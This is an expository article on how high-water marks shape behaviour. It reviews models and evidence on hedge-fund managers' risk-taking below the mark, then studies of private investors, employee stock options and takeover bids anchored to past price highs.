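For η = 0.9 and a 20% fee, −D0 must be less than 0.08. Exposure can then rise above its level at the mark by at most 2% after a 20% drawdown and 7% after a 50% drawdown. The manager must lose 80% of the fund before exposure can rise by 30%, and investors would normally have closed the fund long before then. In the first row of the table, by contrast, a 20% drawdown cuts exposure by 58%.

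Other values of η don't change the result much. Since η is always below 1, −D0 is smaller than the fee rate, so at a 20% fee, a 20% drawdown can raise exposure by at most about 4%. An inside payoff above zero lowers this limit. Even a very generous outside payoff doesn't remove it, because that payoff grows with the mark and so gives the manager another reason to reach new highs before leaving.

Under the same condition, a manager could gamble only if η is above 1/(1 + k), which is 0.83 for a 20% fee, because otherwise D0 cannot be zero or negative. This is equivalent to ω being smaller than k × a. In Drechsler's illustration, ω is 0.07 and k × a is 0.01, so the manager would not gamble at any D0. For gambling to be possible, investors would have to withdraw about 33% of the fund a year instead of 3%, or the Sharpe ratio would have to be below 0.14 instead of 0.375.

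By the formula, such managers would already have exposure at the mark of at least 14 times the fund's assets in the case of rapid withdrawals, and at least five times in the case of the low Sharpe ratio. Few lenders would allow a fund to borrow that much. The model therefore supports de-risking by a manager who faces steady withdrawals much more strongly than one might expect from its two named outcomes, "derisking" and "gambling".

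This bound follows from the formulas in Drechsler's 2011 draft, though he doesn't state it himself. It very probably holds for the 2014 published version too, because slides from NYU Stern that list the published article among their readings give the same expressions for exposure, D0, η and β1. In the article's abstract, Drechsler also reports the same influences as in the draft: a poor outside option, strict termination or high management fees lead managers to reduce risk.

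### Investors who leave after losses

The bound assumes that investors withdraw money at a steady rate. In practice, many leave after a loss, which can produce a much larger increase in risk.

In an extension of the model, Drechsler lets the withdrawal rate rise when the fund falls below a set fraction of its mark. Faster withdrawals shrink the fund and the manager's future fees, so the manager has less to protect and more reason to get back to the mark quickly. At that threshold, exposure jumps upwards by a factor equal to the new value of a divided by the old one.

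In his example, investors withdraw 2% a year while the fund is above 80% of its mark and 10% a year below that, and close it at 60%. The value of *a* rises from 0.04 to 0.12, so exposure triples. The following figures come from solving his equations with the example's parameters.

| Fund's value as a share of its mark | Exposure if withdrawals stay at 2% | Exposure if withdrawals rise to 10% below 80% |
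|---|---|---|
| 100% | 147% | 118% |
| Just above 80% | 92% | 55% |
| Just below 80% | 92% | 166% |
| 60%, the termination threshold | about 0% | 10% |

While the fund is above 80% of its high-water mark, the manager who faces an investor exodus is more careful than the one who doesn't, because crossing that line would be costly. Once the fund falls below it, the manager takes more risk than at the mark. This is a form of gambling for resurrection, but it lasts for only part of the fall, because the manager cuts exposure again as the fund nears the termination threshold.

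A partial exit is therefore more dangerous for investors than a complete one. The manager takes less risk when investors threaten to close the fund, but steady withdrawals encourage the manager to take more risk with the remaining money.

### Risk limits and walking away

Drechsler shows that quitting is never the best choice for a manager who can take as much risk as they like, although managers far below the mark are commonly expected to leave. A manager who plans to quit at 60% of the mark can always do better by planning to quit at 50% and taking more risk at every fund value, which increases the chance of recovering from any given loss. The same argument then applies to 50% and to every lower threshold.

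In the published version, the conclusion depends more on the manager's outside options. Drechsler finds that leaving is still never the best choice if the outside payoff is proportional to the fund's size, but it may be with other kinds of payoff. When it is, the right to leave makes the manager take more risk beforehand, because the manager can leave if the risk goes wrong.

A cap on exposure, which might come from a lender's margin rules or from the investors, can also make leaving worthwhile. It prevents the manager from taking the larger bets that would make staying attractive, so a manager with a good outside payoff may quit after a large loss. The manager leaves sooner when the outside payoff is better and the cap is tighter. A manager inclined to gamble raises exposure as the fund falls, then hits the cap, and leaves if the losses continue.

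Limits on borrowing may help to explain why Plotkin closed Melvin Capital. According to the model, a manager who could borrow without limit would have kept the fund open, but real funds do face limits. The model also leaves out the cost of paying staff, which is probably at least as important.

In one of Drechsler's examples, a manager who stays under a cap that binds at every fund value holds more of the risky asset deep in a drawdown than a manager with no cap. The uncapped manager has a more valuable job and cuts risk sharply to keep it. An investor who imposes a cap therefore gets less risk near the mark but may get more near the termination threshold, where a further loss would end the fund.

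### Management fees and the rising bar

The models differ most on management fees. In Drechsler's draft, a management fee encourages risk because it takes money out of the fund, as withdrawals do. But it also discourages risk because the manager would lose the fee if dismissed. In his example, a management fee of 2% or 4% raises exposure near the high-water mark and lowers it near the termination threshold, where the manager is closest to losing that income.

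*Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure*, by Braun, Riutort and Roche, reaches a different result. In their main model, investors never close the fund because of losses, and the manager's risk rises ever more steeply as the fund falls further below its mark. In their simulations, a higher management fee leads to more risk at every distance below the mark. They describe the management fee as insurance, since its income makes it easier for the manager to go without the uncertain performance fee.

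Part of their explanation is the ratchet effect, in which each new high permanently raises the value the fund must exceed before the manager earns another fee. Suppose a fund is at its mark of 100 and the performance fee is 20%. If the fund gains 1%, the manager takes a fee of 0.2, leaving it at 100.8 with a new mark of 101. It then needs to grow by only 0.2% to return to its mark. If it gains 10% instead, it is left at 108 with a mark of 110, and needs to grow by 1.9%. After a 50% gain, it needs to grow by 7.1%.

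A manager near the mark therefore prefers frequent small highs to occasional large ones and keeps risk low. Far below the mark, overshooting it is a remote concern, so the manager takes more risk. Oddly, a higher performance fee in this model makes the manager more careful at every distance from the mark, because each new high costs the fund more and sets it further back. Fee rates have no such effect on the constant exposure that Panageas and Westerfield found.

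The size of the risks again raises doubts. The 2017 draft of *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* gives a ceiling that exposure approaches as the fund's value falls towards zero. With the draft's main parameters, the ceiling works out at about eight times the fund's assets. A fund with that much exposure would lose everything if the risky asset fell by about an eighth before the manager could trade.

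The result changes if the manager can lose the fund. The 2017 draft also considers a manager who loses it, with no severance, if it falls below a set fraction of its peak. The manager always avoids this by moving everything into the riskless asset as the fund approaches the limit. Interest then slowly raises the fund's value, as long as the interest rate exceeds the management fee. Under this rule, exposure falls steadily as the drawdown deepens, unless the management fee is large and the limit very loose, in which case exposure rises before it falls.

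The draft's comparison of these cases also largely settles the argument about management fees. A manager who earns a management fee takes more risk than one who doesn't if investors tolerate very large drawdowns, but less if they close the fund after a smaller fall. The fee works as insurance only while a loss can't end it, so a manager who could lose the job after a drawdown has a reason to protect the fee.

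In most other models where the fund can close, managers also protect it. In Lan, Wang and Yang's *The economics of hedge funds* (2013), a risk-neutral manager borrows less after losses so that the fund is more likely to survive. By their estimates, management fees make up most of the manager's total pay, which gives the manager a strong reason to keep the fund open.

Yin and Zhang's *Risking or Derisking* (2023) isolates this effect in a simpler, two-period model. Investors close the fund when their money falls below a set fraction of its high-water mark. The manager then loses all future fees but keeps what remains of their own stake in the fund. The larger the share of total pay that comes from future management fees, the less risk the manager takes. The effect is stronger in funds that find it hard to invest more money at the same rate of return, because they have less chance of earning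 large performance fees and depend more on management fees. Yin and Zhang estimate that future management fees make up about 40% of the average manager's total pay and future performance fees about 30%. The rest comes from the manager's own stake.

These models with closure are probably the better guide to an ordinary hedge fund. Ben-David and colleagues found that funds well below their marks disappear much more often than others, so their managers can hardly ignore the possibility of losing the fund. But the models make survival look easier than it is. Most assume that prices move smoothly, which lets the manager reduce exposure gradually and stop exactly at the level where investors would close the fund. A sudden fall in prices could take the fund past that level. Mu, Yan and Liang (2021) study such jumps in *Optimal risk taking under high-water mark contract with jump risk*. A manager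 who fears them has a reason to start cutting risk earlier, while the fund is still well above the closure level.

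## What hedge-fund managers do below the high-water mark

Hedge-fund managers below their high-water mark take slightly more risk, on average, than managers above it. The difference is small enough that researchers have disagreed about whether it exists. It is far less than the unlimited gambling in Carpenter's model, and the data also show little of the steep cut in risk predicted by models in which the fund can be closed.

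The best data come from Form PF, which large hedge funds file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Because filing is mandatory and confidential, managers have less reason to disguise a bad month than when they report to a commercial database. Spencer Andrews and Salil Gadgil of the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, used these filings for *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, which covers 10,274 fund-years (one fund over one calendar year) from 2013 to 2022. The median fund had assets of about $1.1 billion, and volatility (the standard deviation of monthly returns) averaged about 4%.

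### Measuring the response

Form PF doesn't record high-water marks, so Andrews and Gadgil reconstructed them from returns after fees. In their reconstruction, each fund starts level with its mark, and the mark can rise only at the end of a year. A fund counts as below its mark in June if it is worth less than its mark at the end of the previous December. By this measure, funds were above their marks at midyear in 63% of fund-years.

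The method gives each fund a single high-water mark, although investors who entered at different times have different marks. If a fund was already below its mark when it first filed, the method treats it as being at the mark. Both simplifications put some funds in the wrong group, so the measured response is probably smaller than the real one.

Comparing the volatility of funds above and below their marks would be misleading, because a volatile fund is more likely to end up far from its mark in either direction. Clare and Motson, in *Locking in the profits or putting it all on black?*, found exactly this pattern. Funds close to their marks had the lowest volatility, and volatility was higher both well above and well below. Andrews and Gadgil therefore looked at how each fund's volatility changed from the first half of the year to the second. Their regression has the form

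change in volatility = b1 × (1 if above the mark in June, otherwise 0) + b2 × first-half volatility + b3 × change in autocorrelation + b4 × investor flows + year effect + strategy effect.

First-half volatility controls for mean reversion. Six monthly returns give only a rough measure of a fund's risk, so a fund that looks unusually volatile from January to June will usually look calmer afterwards even if its manager changes nothing. The estimate of b2 is about −0.48, which means that if one fund's first-half volatility is a percentage point higher than that of an otherwise similar fund, about half of that gap disappears by the second half. Many funds fall below their marks through large swings, so without this control their managers could appear to be cutting risk when they weren't.

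Autocorrelation is the tendency of one month's return to resemble the previous month's. It is often high in funds whose assets are hard to price, because their reported values adjust slowly to the market. This smoothing makes a fund look less volatile than it is, and a change in smoothing during the year could be mistaken for a change in risk. The remaining terms control for money entering or leaving the fund and for differences between years and strategies.

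With these controls, volatility rose by 0.1 percentage points more in funds below their marks than in funds above them. This figure comes from the paper's table of results, which gives a coefficient of −0.001 with a standard error of 0.0004. The introduction incorrectly gives 0.2 points, which matches the coefficient on a different variable, a fund's rank among its peers.

For a fund with average volatility, the effect is to raise monthly volatility from 4.0% to 4.1%, or annual volatility from about 13.9% to 14.2%, an increase most investors would not notice.

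The effect also varies from year to year. Funds below their marks increased their volatility relative to the others in seven of the ten years, but the difference was significant at the 5% level in only three. It was largest in 2022, at 0.8 points, and reversed in 2020, when volatility rose by 0.3 points less in funds below their marks. Many of those funds had probably just been through the market crash of March 2020, so their volatility may have had further to fall than the regression allows for. The overall result doesn't depend on 2022 alone, since the other nine yearly estimates average about 0.1 points.

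Andrews and Gadgil warn that hedge funds could amplify market turmoil, because a general fall in prices pushes many of them below their high-water marks at once. Of the 2020 and 2022 estimates, only the 2022 one is consistent with that concern.

The gap also varied by strategy. It was about 0.5 points among event-driven funds, which trade on mergers and other corporate events, and about 0.25 points among equity funds. Among multi-strategy and relative-value funds, it was close to zero.

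### Are managers responding to the mark or to their rivals?

A fund below its high-water mark has usually also done worse than other funds, and managers respond more strongly to trailing other funds than to being below the mark. Funds with the worst returns in the first half of the year increased their volatility by 0.4 points more than the middle three-fifths of funds did, and those with the best returns increased it by 0.2 points more.

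Andrews and Gadgil test the mark and the ranking in separate regressions, so their results can't show whether the mark matters by itself. Suppose nine in ten of the worst-performing fifth of funds were below their marks and nine in ten of the best-performing fifth were above theirs. If managers responded only to their ranking, volatility would still rise by about 0.14 points more in funds below the mark, which is more than the effect Andrews and Gadgil found. The nine in ten is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Their study shows that managers below the mark take a little more risk, but it is weak evidence that the performance fee is the reason.

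de Figueiredo, Rawley and Shelef (2013), in *Bad Bets*, come closer to isolating the fee, because they use differences in incentives that managers didn't choose. They report that risk-taking rises by 50% when a fund falls below the level at which it earns performance fees, and that performance falls by 2.3 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence that the fee has some effect, but the size is hard to believe as a description of the typical fund. An increase of 50% would take monthly volatility from 4% to 6%. Even in 2022, the Form PF data show an increase less than half as large.

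### Which funds respond most

Andrews and Gadgil also tested whether the response depends on a fund's investors, manager and portfolio. The table gives the extra rise in monthly volatility below the mark, calculated from their rounded coefficients. A negative figure means volatility rose less below the mark than above it.

| Characteristic | Lower case | Extra volatility (points) | Higher case | Extra volatility (points) |
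|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money investors can withdraw within 30 days | none | about 0 | all | 0.3 |
| Share held by the five largest investors | 25% | about 0 | 100% | 0.3 |
| Assets the fund can sell within 30 days | none | −0.1 | all | 0.2 |
| Manager has money in the fund | no | 0.3 | yes | about 0 |
| Fund borrows | no | 0.2 | yes | 0.1 |
| Fund uses derivatives | no | 0.5 | yes | 0.1 |

The first two rows suggest that managers take more risk when they fear losing investors. A manager below the mark has little time to recover if investors can leave within a month, and one departure can do serious damage if five investors own most of the fund. But in the median fund, investors can't withdraw anything within 30 days, so the average effect of 0.1 points comes mainly from a minority of funds and is close to zero in many of the others.

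Funds respond more strongly when their portfolios are easy to sell, probably because managers can change them quickly. Funds that trade heavily also respond more. Funds that borrow respond less, although this result is only marginally significant. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that lenders may watch these funds closely or force them to reduce their positions.

Managers had their own money in 73% of the funds, and in those funds they barely changed their risk in response to the high-water mark. But among the worst-performing fifth of funds, managers with a stake increased risk about as much as managers without one, so a personal stake does not reliably prevent gambling.

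### How managers raise risk

In most of the models, a manager raises risk by borrowing more to buy a single risky asset. Real managers below the mark don't seem to do this, since their leverage (total positions relative to the fund's net assets) didn't rise significantly more than that of managers above the mark.

The worst-performing fifth of funds increased their leverage by about 10% of net assets more than their peers did. But the average fund already held positions worth five times its net assets, so the difference is only about 2% of its positions. The difference isn't statistically significant when off-balance-sheet positions, which include many derivatives, are excluded.

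Funds below their marks changed their mix of asset classes more than other funds did. They also traded less, with growth in monthly turnover 2.6 percentage points lower. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that poor performers may be moving into positions that are more expensive to exit. If so, the increase in volatility could understate the increase in risk, because hard-to-sell assets often have smooth reported prices until someone has to sell them.

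The returns of funds below the mark also became more sensitive to those of the hedge-fund industry. Beta is the percentage by which a fund typically moves when an index moves by 1%. Measured against an average of more than 3,000 hedge funds, the beta of funds below the mark rose by 0.12 relative to funds above it. So at least part of the extra risk seems to come from trades that other hedge funds were also making.

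### Smaller disagreements than the conclusions suggest

Earlier researchers used commercial databases, and their findings seem to conflict. Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2000), in *Careers and Survival*, found that managers responded to their ranking among other funds but not to the high-water mark. Clare and Motson found responses to both. Cai, Jiang and Molyboga, in *Risk-taking behavior of Commodity Trading Advisors*, also found a response to the high-water mark among managed-futures funds.

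All three studies divided funds into those above and below their marks in June, then checked which funds had a larger increase in volatility than the median fund over the rest of the year. If the mark made no difference, about half of each group would have an above-median increase. The table shows how much more common such an increase was among funds below the mark, and among funds with below-median returns. The figures for the two later studies are converted from the odds ratios they report.

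| Study | Data | Below the mark | Below-median returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Hedge and managed-futures funds, 1989–98 | +1.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Clare and Motson | 4,990 hedge funds, 1994–2007 | +2.3 points | +6.8 points |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,994 managed-futures funds, 1994–2014 | +3.7 points | not reported in this form |

Brown and colleagues found that 51.1% of funds below the mark had a large increase in risk, compared with 49.4% of funds above it. The difference isn't significant at the 5% level and was reversed in some years, so they reasonably treated it as indistinguishable from zero. But it has the same direction and nearly the same size as the effect Clare and Motson found. The two studies differ mainly on whether this small effect is distinguishable from zero. In both, a fund's ranking matters about three times as much as being below the mark.

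Jens Jackwerth of the University of Konstanz used a different method in *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds*. A fund has only 12 monthly returns a year, too few to show how its risk varies with both the time of year and the distance from the mark. Jackwerth therefore divided each fund's returns by that fund's own volatility, to make calm and volatile funds comparable, and pooled some 721,000 monthly returns from 12,060 funds between 1994 and 2018. He then measured the spread of these returns for each month of the year and each distance from the mark. If managers never changed their risk, the spread would be 1 in every case.

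Models that cover only one year predict that managers sharply increase risk just below the mark as the year ends, then become cautious once the fund has passed it. Jackwerth found neither pattern, and risk stayed almost flat. This does not necessarily contradict the Form PF results, because an increase from 4.0% to 4.1% would appear on his scale as a change from 1 to 1.025, which is also almost flat.

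The exception was funds far below their marks, which took more risk in October and, less clearly, in May. Jackwerth links this to audits, which 62% of funds had in December and 6% in June in the one database that recorded the dates. He argues that managers take the extra risk early enough for any gains to count in the audited results, but this doesn't explain why they would stop in November.

The financial crisis may be a better explanation for the October peak. According to Clare and Motson, the average hedge fund lost 15.5% in the first ten months of 2008, so a large share of the observations far below the mark may come from October 2008, an exceptionally turbulent month. Jackwerth tested the precision of his results by repeatedly drawing new samples of funds, but this doesn't show how much the results depend on a single month that affected nearly every fund.

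Clare and Motson also compared funds by their distance from the mark. Using June, they found a significant increase in risk among funds from 5% above their mark to 15% below it, but not among funds further below. Risk rose at every level below the mark when they used August instead. This fits the idea that managers far below the mark take more risk as the end of the year approaches.

Part of the difference in risk-taking between funds below the mark and funds above it comes from the managers above it. Funds more than 15% above their mark in June reduced their risk, apparently to protect the fee they had already earned. Comparing the two groups therefore overstates how much the funds below the mark increased their risk.

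### Fees, missing funds and size

Returns after fees can make funds below the mark look riskier than they are. If a fund above its mark gains 5% and charges a 20% performance fee, its investors receive 4%. If the fund then loses money, it cancels some of the fee it has set aside but not yet paid, which reduces the investors' loss. A fund below its mark has no performance fee to charge or cancel, so the same trades produce larger swings in its investors' returns.

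Cai and colleagues estimate that managed-futures funds had average monthly volatility of 4.73% before fees and 4.25% after, a gap several times larger than the effect researchers are looking for. Andrews and Gadgil avoid the problem because Form PF includes returns before fees. Clare and Motson estimated them, as did Cai and colleagues. Jackwerth used returns after fees, so his almost flat result may mean that managers below the mark take slightly less risk than managers above it.

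*Compensation Options, Managerial Incentives, and Risk Taking in Hedge Funds* (Holland, Kazemi and Li, 2010) uses 6,419 observations from 1994 to 2008. Volatility rose in funds more than 10% below their highest value of the past three years and fell in funds at new highs. Here too, fees could produce some of that pattern even if managers did nothing.

Another weakness of commercial databases is that managers choose whether to report. Aragon and Nanda point out in *Strategic Delays and Clustering in Hedge Fund Reported Returns* (2017) that managers may delay publishing poor returns to protect the money they expect from new investors. Cai and colleagues note that managers who are closing a fund often don't report its last few months, which are likely to be its most volatile. If a manager gambles and loses everything, the final losses may be missing from the data.

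Form PF solves only part of this problem. Filing is compulsory, but Andrews and Gadgil left out any fund-year with a missing monthly return, which would exclude a fund that closed in September. Brown and colleagues also required a full year of returns, as did Clare and Motson. All of these studies are therefore better evidence about managers who survived the year than about those who made a last desperate bet.

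Fund size doesn't neatly explain the disagreements. The median fund in the Form PF data is about 20 times as large as the one in Jackwerth's, and a large, established fund has more management fees to protect. But Jackwerth found nearly the same pattern in large and small funds. Clare and Motson found that large funds responded more strongly to the mark, but Cai and colleagues found that small funds did, as did Holland and colleagues, though less clearly.

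### Having a mark and being below it

*Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds* (Aragon and Nanda, 2012) found that managers take more risk after poor results, but that this response is much weaker in funds with a high-water mark. This result and Andrews and Gadgil's finding that managers below a mark take more risk can both be true, because Aragon and Nanda compared funds that have a mark with funds that don't, whereas Andrews and Gadgil compared funds above and below their marks.

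Suppose a fund opened the year at 100, stands at 90 in June and can take a bet with an even chance of ending the year at 110 or 70. If the bet wins, a 20% performance fee pays the manager 2, with or without a high-water mark. If it loses and the fee resets each year, the manager can earn a fee on any gain above 70 from January. With a high-water mark, the fund must first gain 43% to get back to 100 before the manager can earn a fee. The mark lowers the fees the manager can expect after a loss, so it should discourage the bet.

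A high-water mark makes managers more careful after losses than a yearly reset would, even though managers below their marks still take a little more risk than those above. An investor who removed the mark to stop managers from gambling would probably make the problem worse.

### Does the threat of closure make managers careful?

Brown and colleagues thought managers limit their risk-taking because a failed gamble could end their careers. They followed 715 managers listed in a directory of offshore funds from 1989 to 1995. Of these, 278 dropped out of the directory before the final year, and they found only five cases of a manager coming back. Some of the others may have found work at funds outside the directory, but the figures suggest that managers who left often had poor prospects. Volatile hedge funds were also more likely to close than less volatile ones with similar performance and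 age.

Cai and colleagues tested this idea by comparing good and bad times for managed-futures funds. Managers below their marks took more risk between 1994 and 2008, when the industry was doing well, but not clearly between 2009 and 2014, when many more funds were closing. The difference was clearest when the years were divided by whether the industry's index rose or fell, with managers below their marks taking more risk only in years when it rose. When the years were divided by the rate of closures instead, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Bad years seem to make these managers more careful, but it is less certain that fear of closure is the reason.

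The same study found that managers who trade on their own judgment raised risk more than those who follow algorithms. For funds that were below their marks and had raised their risk, it estimated that the extra risk brought managers about 0.25% a year in additional fees between 1994 and 2008, while investors' return per unit of risk fell by about 4.5%.

Other evidence suggests that the threat of closure can lead managers to take more risk. Aragon and Nanda found that managers were less likely to raise risk after poor results when their funds were in little immediate danger of liquidation. In the Form PF data, too, the response was strongest in funds whose investors could withdraw their money quickly.

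These results are compatible if the threat of closure affects managers differently depending on whether they can still avoid it. A manager who can keep the fund open by taking less risk has a reason to do so, while one whose investors are likely to leave anyway may take more risk, as in Drechsler's model with faster withdrawals after losses. This remains an interpretation, because the researchers didn't observe what managers expected.

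### Which models fit the data

Carpenter's model, which has a single final date, predicts that risk climbs without limit as a fund's value falls, but none of these studies found that. Panageas and Westerfield predict constant exposure, which is much closer to what the studies found for funds near their marks, even though they make the unrealistic assumption that investors never close a fund.

Models in which managers cut risk to avoid closure have realistic assumptions, but they fit the evidence less well than those assumptions might suggest. *The economics of hedge funds* predicts that leverage falls after poor performance, but Andrews and Gadgil found no fall among funds below their marks, and a slight rise among the worst performers. The funds they studied may have been too far from closure for the threat to affect how much risk managers took. Some managers may also have cut risk sharply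 while others raised it, so that the changes offset each other in the averages.

Hodder and Jackwerth's model with several yearly fees, which Jackwerth compared with his own results, probably matches the data best. Over a five-year contract, the manager takes nearly constant risk around the mark, gambles when the fund is far below it, and becomes careful again just before the point of dismissal. The data show the constant risk and, less certainly, the gambling. They don't show the final caution, perhaps because funds close to that point often stop reporting, or because investors don't all leave at one fixed level as they do in the model.

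*Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts* found that as funds fall below their marks, their returns become more variable, their expected returns fall and more of them close. This gives some support to the idea that funds become riskier further below their marks. But a fund about to close may become more volatile either because its manager is gambling or because it has to sell assets at bad prices. Form PF could help separate these explanations, since it records borrowing and holdings as well as returns, but Andrews and Gadgil divided funds only into those above and below the mark. Their analysis therefore treats a fund 2% below its mark the same as one 40% below.

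## Investors who judge a share by its past high

A fund manager below the high-water mark earns no performance fee and may soon lose investors, so the hedge-fund data can't show how much the old peak matters in itself. Nobody pays private shareholders for reaching a new high or closes their accounts after a fall. If a past high changes what they do, the reason must be how they compare prices or what they expect prices to do next.

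Many studies of past highs use the 52-week high, the highest price a share has reached in the past year, because financial media routinely report it. Unlike a share's all-time peak, the 52-week high can fall. If a share peaked at 100 thirteen months ago and its highest price in the past year was 80, its peak is still 100 but its 52-week high is now 80.

Private investors also tend to sell shares that have gained value sooner than shares that have lost value, a habit called the disposition effect. Researchers usually measure the gain or loss from the purchase price. One possible explanation is the value function, which describes people as cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses.

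### Selling above an old peak

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested whether the peak has an effect of its own. They used the records of about 8,800 customers of Barclays Stockbroking, a British online broker, from 2012 to 2016, and about 2.4 million home purchases in England and Wales between 1995 and 2019. They defined a share's past peak as the highest price that it reached while the investor owned it and then did not exceed for at least a week. For homes, the period was nine months. A rising share can therefore be above its past peak until it sets a new one.

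For shares, the researchers looked at days on which an investor sold at least one holding, and checked which one it was.

| Current price | Chance of selling a share on such a day | Chance of selling a home in a given quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Below the purchase price | 11.4% | 0.75% |
| Above the purchase price, below the past peak | 17.1% | 0.85% |
| Above the past peak | 26.1% | 1.16% |

Investors were more than twice as likely to sell a share above its past peak as one below its purchase price. The difference for homes was smaller, but it grew to about the same size once the researchers accounted for length of ownership and property type.

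Passing the old peak has a separate effect on selling, but a smaller one than the table suggests. A share that has just passed its peak has usually also risen since yesterday and since last week, and these gains encourage selling too. When the researchers included several such comparisons in one regression, along with the size of each gain and each investor's general tendency to sell, passing the peak raised the chance of a sale by only 2.5 percentage points. That is about the same as the effect of a rise since yesterday (2.4 points) and half the effect of a gain since purchase (5.1 points). But each further 1% above the peak added another 1.5 points, while the size of the gain since yesterday made no difference.

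Investors also seem to judge a share against the price they saw when they last checked their account. Investors tend to sell more readily when a share has gained since purchase, but Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues found in *Investor Logins and the Disposition Effect* (2025) that even a small loss since the last login cancelled this effect. They suggest that investors use whichever reference price is higher, which would make them more likely to use a past peak than most other prices.

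### Price targets, regret and hopes of a recovery

An investor can sell at a new high without caring about the old one. Suppose someone buys a share at 80 and plans from the start to sell it at 100. They sell on the first day the price reaches 100, which must be its highest price since the purchase.

Brettschneider, Burro and Henderson (2025), in *Make Hay While the Sun Shines*, note that fixed targets like this are the best plan under many theories, including prospect theory. They examined the trades of American households at a discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Only 31.6% of profitable sales took place on the day the share reached its highest price since purchase, so fixed targets can explain at most about a third of those sales. The rest took place below the maximum, so a past peak does not stop investors from selling.

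Two explanations, regret and a belief that prices revert, give the peak itself a larger role. Selling below the peak makes the missed opportunity final, so an owner who wants to avoid regret delays selling. In *Too Proud to Stop*, Viefers and Strack model such a seller, who compares each decision with the best one in hindsight. An owner who believes that prices revert may take the peak as the share's true value and expect the price to return to it.

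Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested the role of regret by comparing peaks from before and after the investor bought the share, since investors can't regret failing to sell a share they didn't own. They used the highest price of the past year as the peak. Passing a peak that came after the purchase raised the chance of a sale by 3.0 percentage points. For peaks from before the purchase, the estimate was −0.15 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

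This comparison also helps to rule out two other explanations. The 52-week high is public whether or not an investor owned the share when it was set, so if it affected sales merely by catching people's attention, peaks from before the purchase should have mattered as well. Fixed price targets should also have produced extra sales when a share passed one of those earlier peaks, because the share is usually then at its highest price since the purchase.

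The researchers also found that when investors logged in, they were more likely to buy more of a share they already owned the further it was below its peak. This was true whether the peak came before or after they first bought the share. But they bought less the further the share was below the price they had paid.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues see strong support here for a belief that the price will recover and weaker support for regret. That seems right, because regret over a missed sale is a reason to hold a share but not to buy more, whereas thinking the share is cheap compared with its old price is a reason to do both. Regret may still be needed to explain why only peaks during ownership affect sales, unless owners pay more attention to those peaks.

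If investors were expecting a recovery, they were wrong on average. The shares they sold above the past peak beat the FTSE 100, the main index of large British companies, by 2.0% over the next year, while the shares they kept below the peak trailed it by 1.3%. On a £1,000 holding, the difference is about £33 before tax.

### Which price people use in the laboratory

In market data, researchers have to infer the reference price from sales. Experiments give them more control, but the results disagree about the peak.

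Gneezy (2005), in *Updating the Reference Level*, designed an experiment to avoid some of the difficulties of testing the disposition effect with market data. Participants' selling decisions suggested that they used the past peak as their reference level. Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2011), in *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, showed people series of share prices and asked at what selling price they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. The first and last prices influenced the answers more than the prices in between, where a peak usually falls.

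Part of the disagreement may come from the question asked, since a person can feel satisfied with a price well below the peak and still wait for a better one. The hypothetical prices also passed within minutes, while a real owner may spend months looking at an account that used to be worth more. The Barclays data partly support both experiments, since the purchase price and the peak each had an effect. But the laboratory results give little reason to treat the peak as everyone's main reference point.

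### Employees with stock options

Companies often pay employees partly in stock options, which give the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price for a number of years. An employee who can buy at 20 when the share trades at 60 can exercise the option, sell the share and keep 40. Waiting preserves the chance of a larger gain but leaves the 40 at risk.

Heath, Huddart and Lang (1999), in *Psychological Factors and Stock Option Exercise*, studied more than 50,000 employees at seven companies. Employees exercised about twice as many options when the share price rose above its highest level of the previous year. Since employees commonly sell the shares straight away, this suggests that they reduce their risk more when the price passes its old high than when it is below it.

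After a price rise, an employee may want to reduce risk simply because more of their wealth depends on one share. Suppose the employee has 60 in savings and an option to buy a share at 20. If the share rises from 40 to 60, the option's exercise value doubles from 20 to 40, and grows from 25% to 40% of the employee's total wealth. *Why Do Employees Exercise Options Early?* (2019) points out that both a psychological theory and a wish to diversify predict more exercise after such a rise.

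But the wish to diversify should grow gradually with the price, so it doesn't explain why option exercise would jump as the price passes last year's high. Klein's *How do Executives Exercise Their Stock Options?* covers 14,000 top American executives. Measures of the need to diversify explained their decisions particularly poorly, and past highs and lows did better. The make-up of each executive's option holdings mattered more, as did practical rules such as the dates on which options could first be exercised. The past high seems to affect when people cash in, but it isn't the main reason they do.

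### Takeover bids at the 52-week high

In February 2008 Microsoft offered $31 a share for Yahoo, 62% more than Yahoo's closing price. Press reports noted that the bid was still below Yahoo's 52-week high of $34.08, and that boards typically demand at least the 52-week high. Yahoo turned the offer down.

Baker, Pan and Wurgler (2012), in *The effect of reference point prices on mergers and acquisitions*, cite this case and show that the pattern is general. They compared 7,020 bids for American public companies from 1984 to 2007 with the targets' past highs. They ignored the 30 days before each announcement, so that rumours of the bid could not create the high. The 52-week high was the most common single offer price, though most offers differed from it. Offers also clustered at the highs of the past 13, 26, 39 and 104 weeks.

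The high affected other bids too. When a target's 52-week high was up to 25% above its current price, a 10% higher high was associated with an offer about 3.3% higher. When the high was 25% to 75% above the current price, the same difference was associated with an offer only about 1% higher. Baker and colleagues note that this weakening fits the value function, in which each further step away from the reference point matters less. Another possible reason is that a board can't credibly demand a price from before the company's shares collapsed.

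The chance that a bid would succeed also rose by between 4.4% and 6.4% when the offer was even slightly above the 52-week high, after allowing for the general effect of a higher price. This increase is modest, given that about three quarters of bids with a known outcome succeeded, but a few extra cents a share would hardly affect the outcome if shareholders cared only about the money.

Baker and colleagues tested whether a target's 52-week high matters only because it is a good estimate of what the company could be worth under better managers. They replaced the target's high with that of the whole stock market, which new managers at one company can't bring back. A market high that was 10% higher still went with offers about 3.1% higher. This is good evidence that bidders aren't only paying for the chance to fix a badly run company, but it doesn't rule out that they expect the whole market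 to recover.

The bidders' shareholders seemed to think the 52-week high led to overpayment. For each 10% that the high added to an offer, the bidder's share-price reaction to the announcement was 2.45% worse. If the high's influence was entirely arbitrary, it shifted about $116 billion, or 9.6% of the total premium, from bidders to targets in the 4,853 completed deals.

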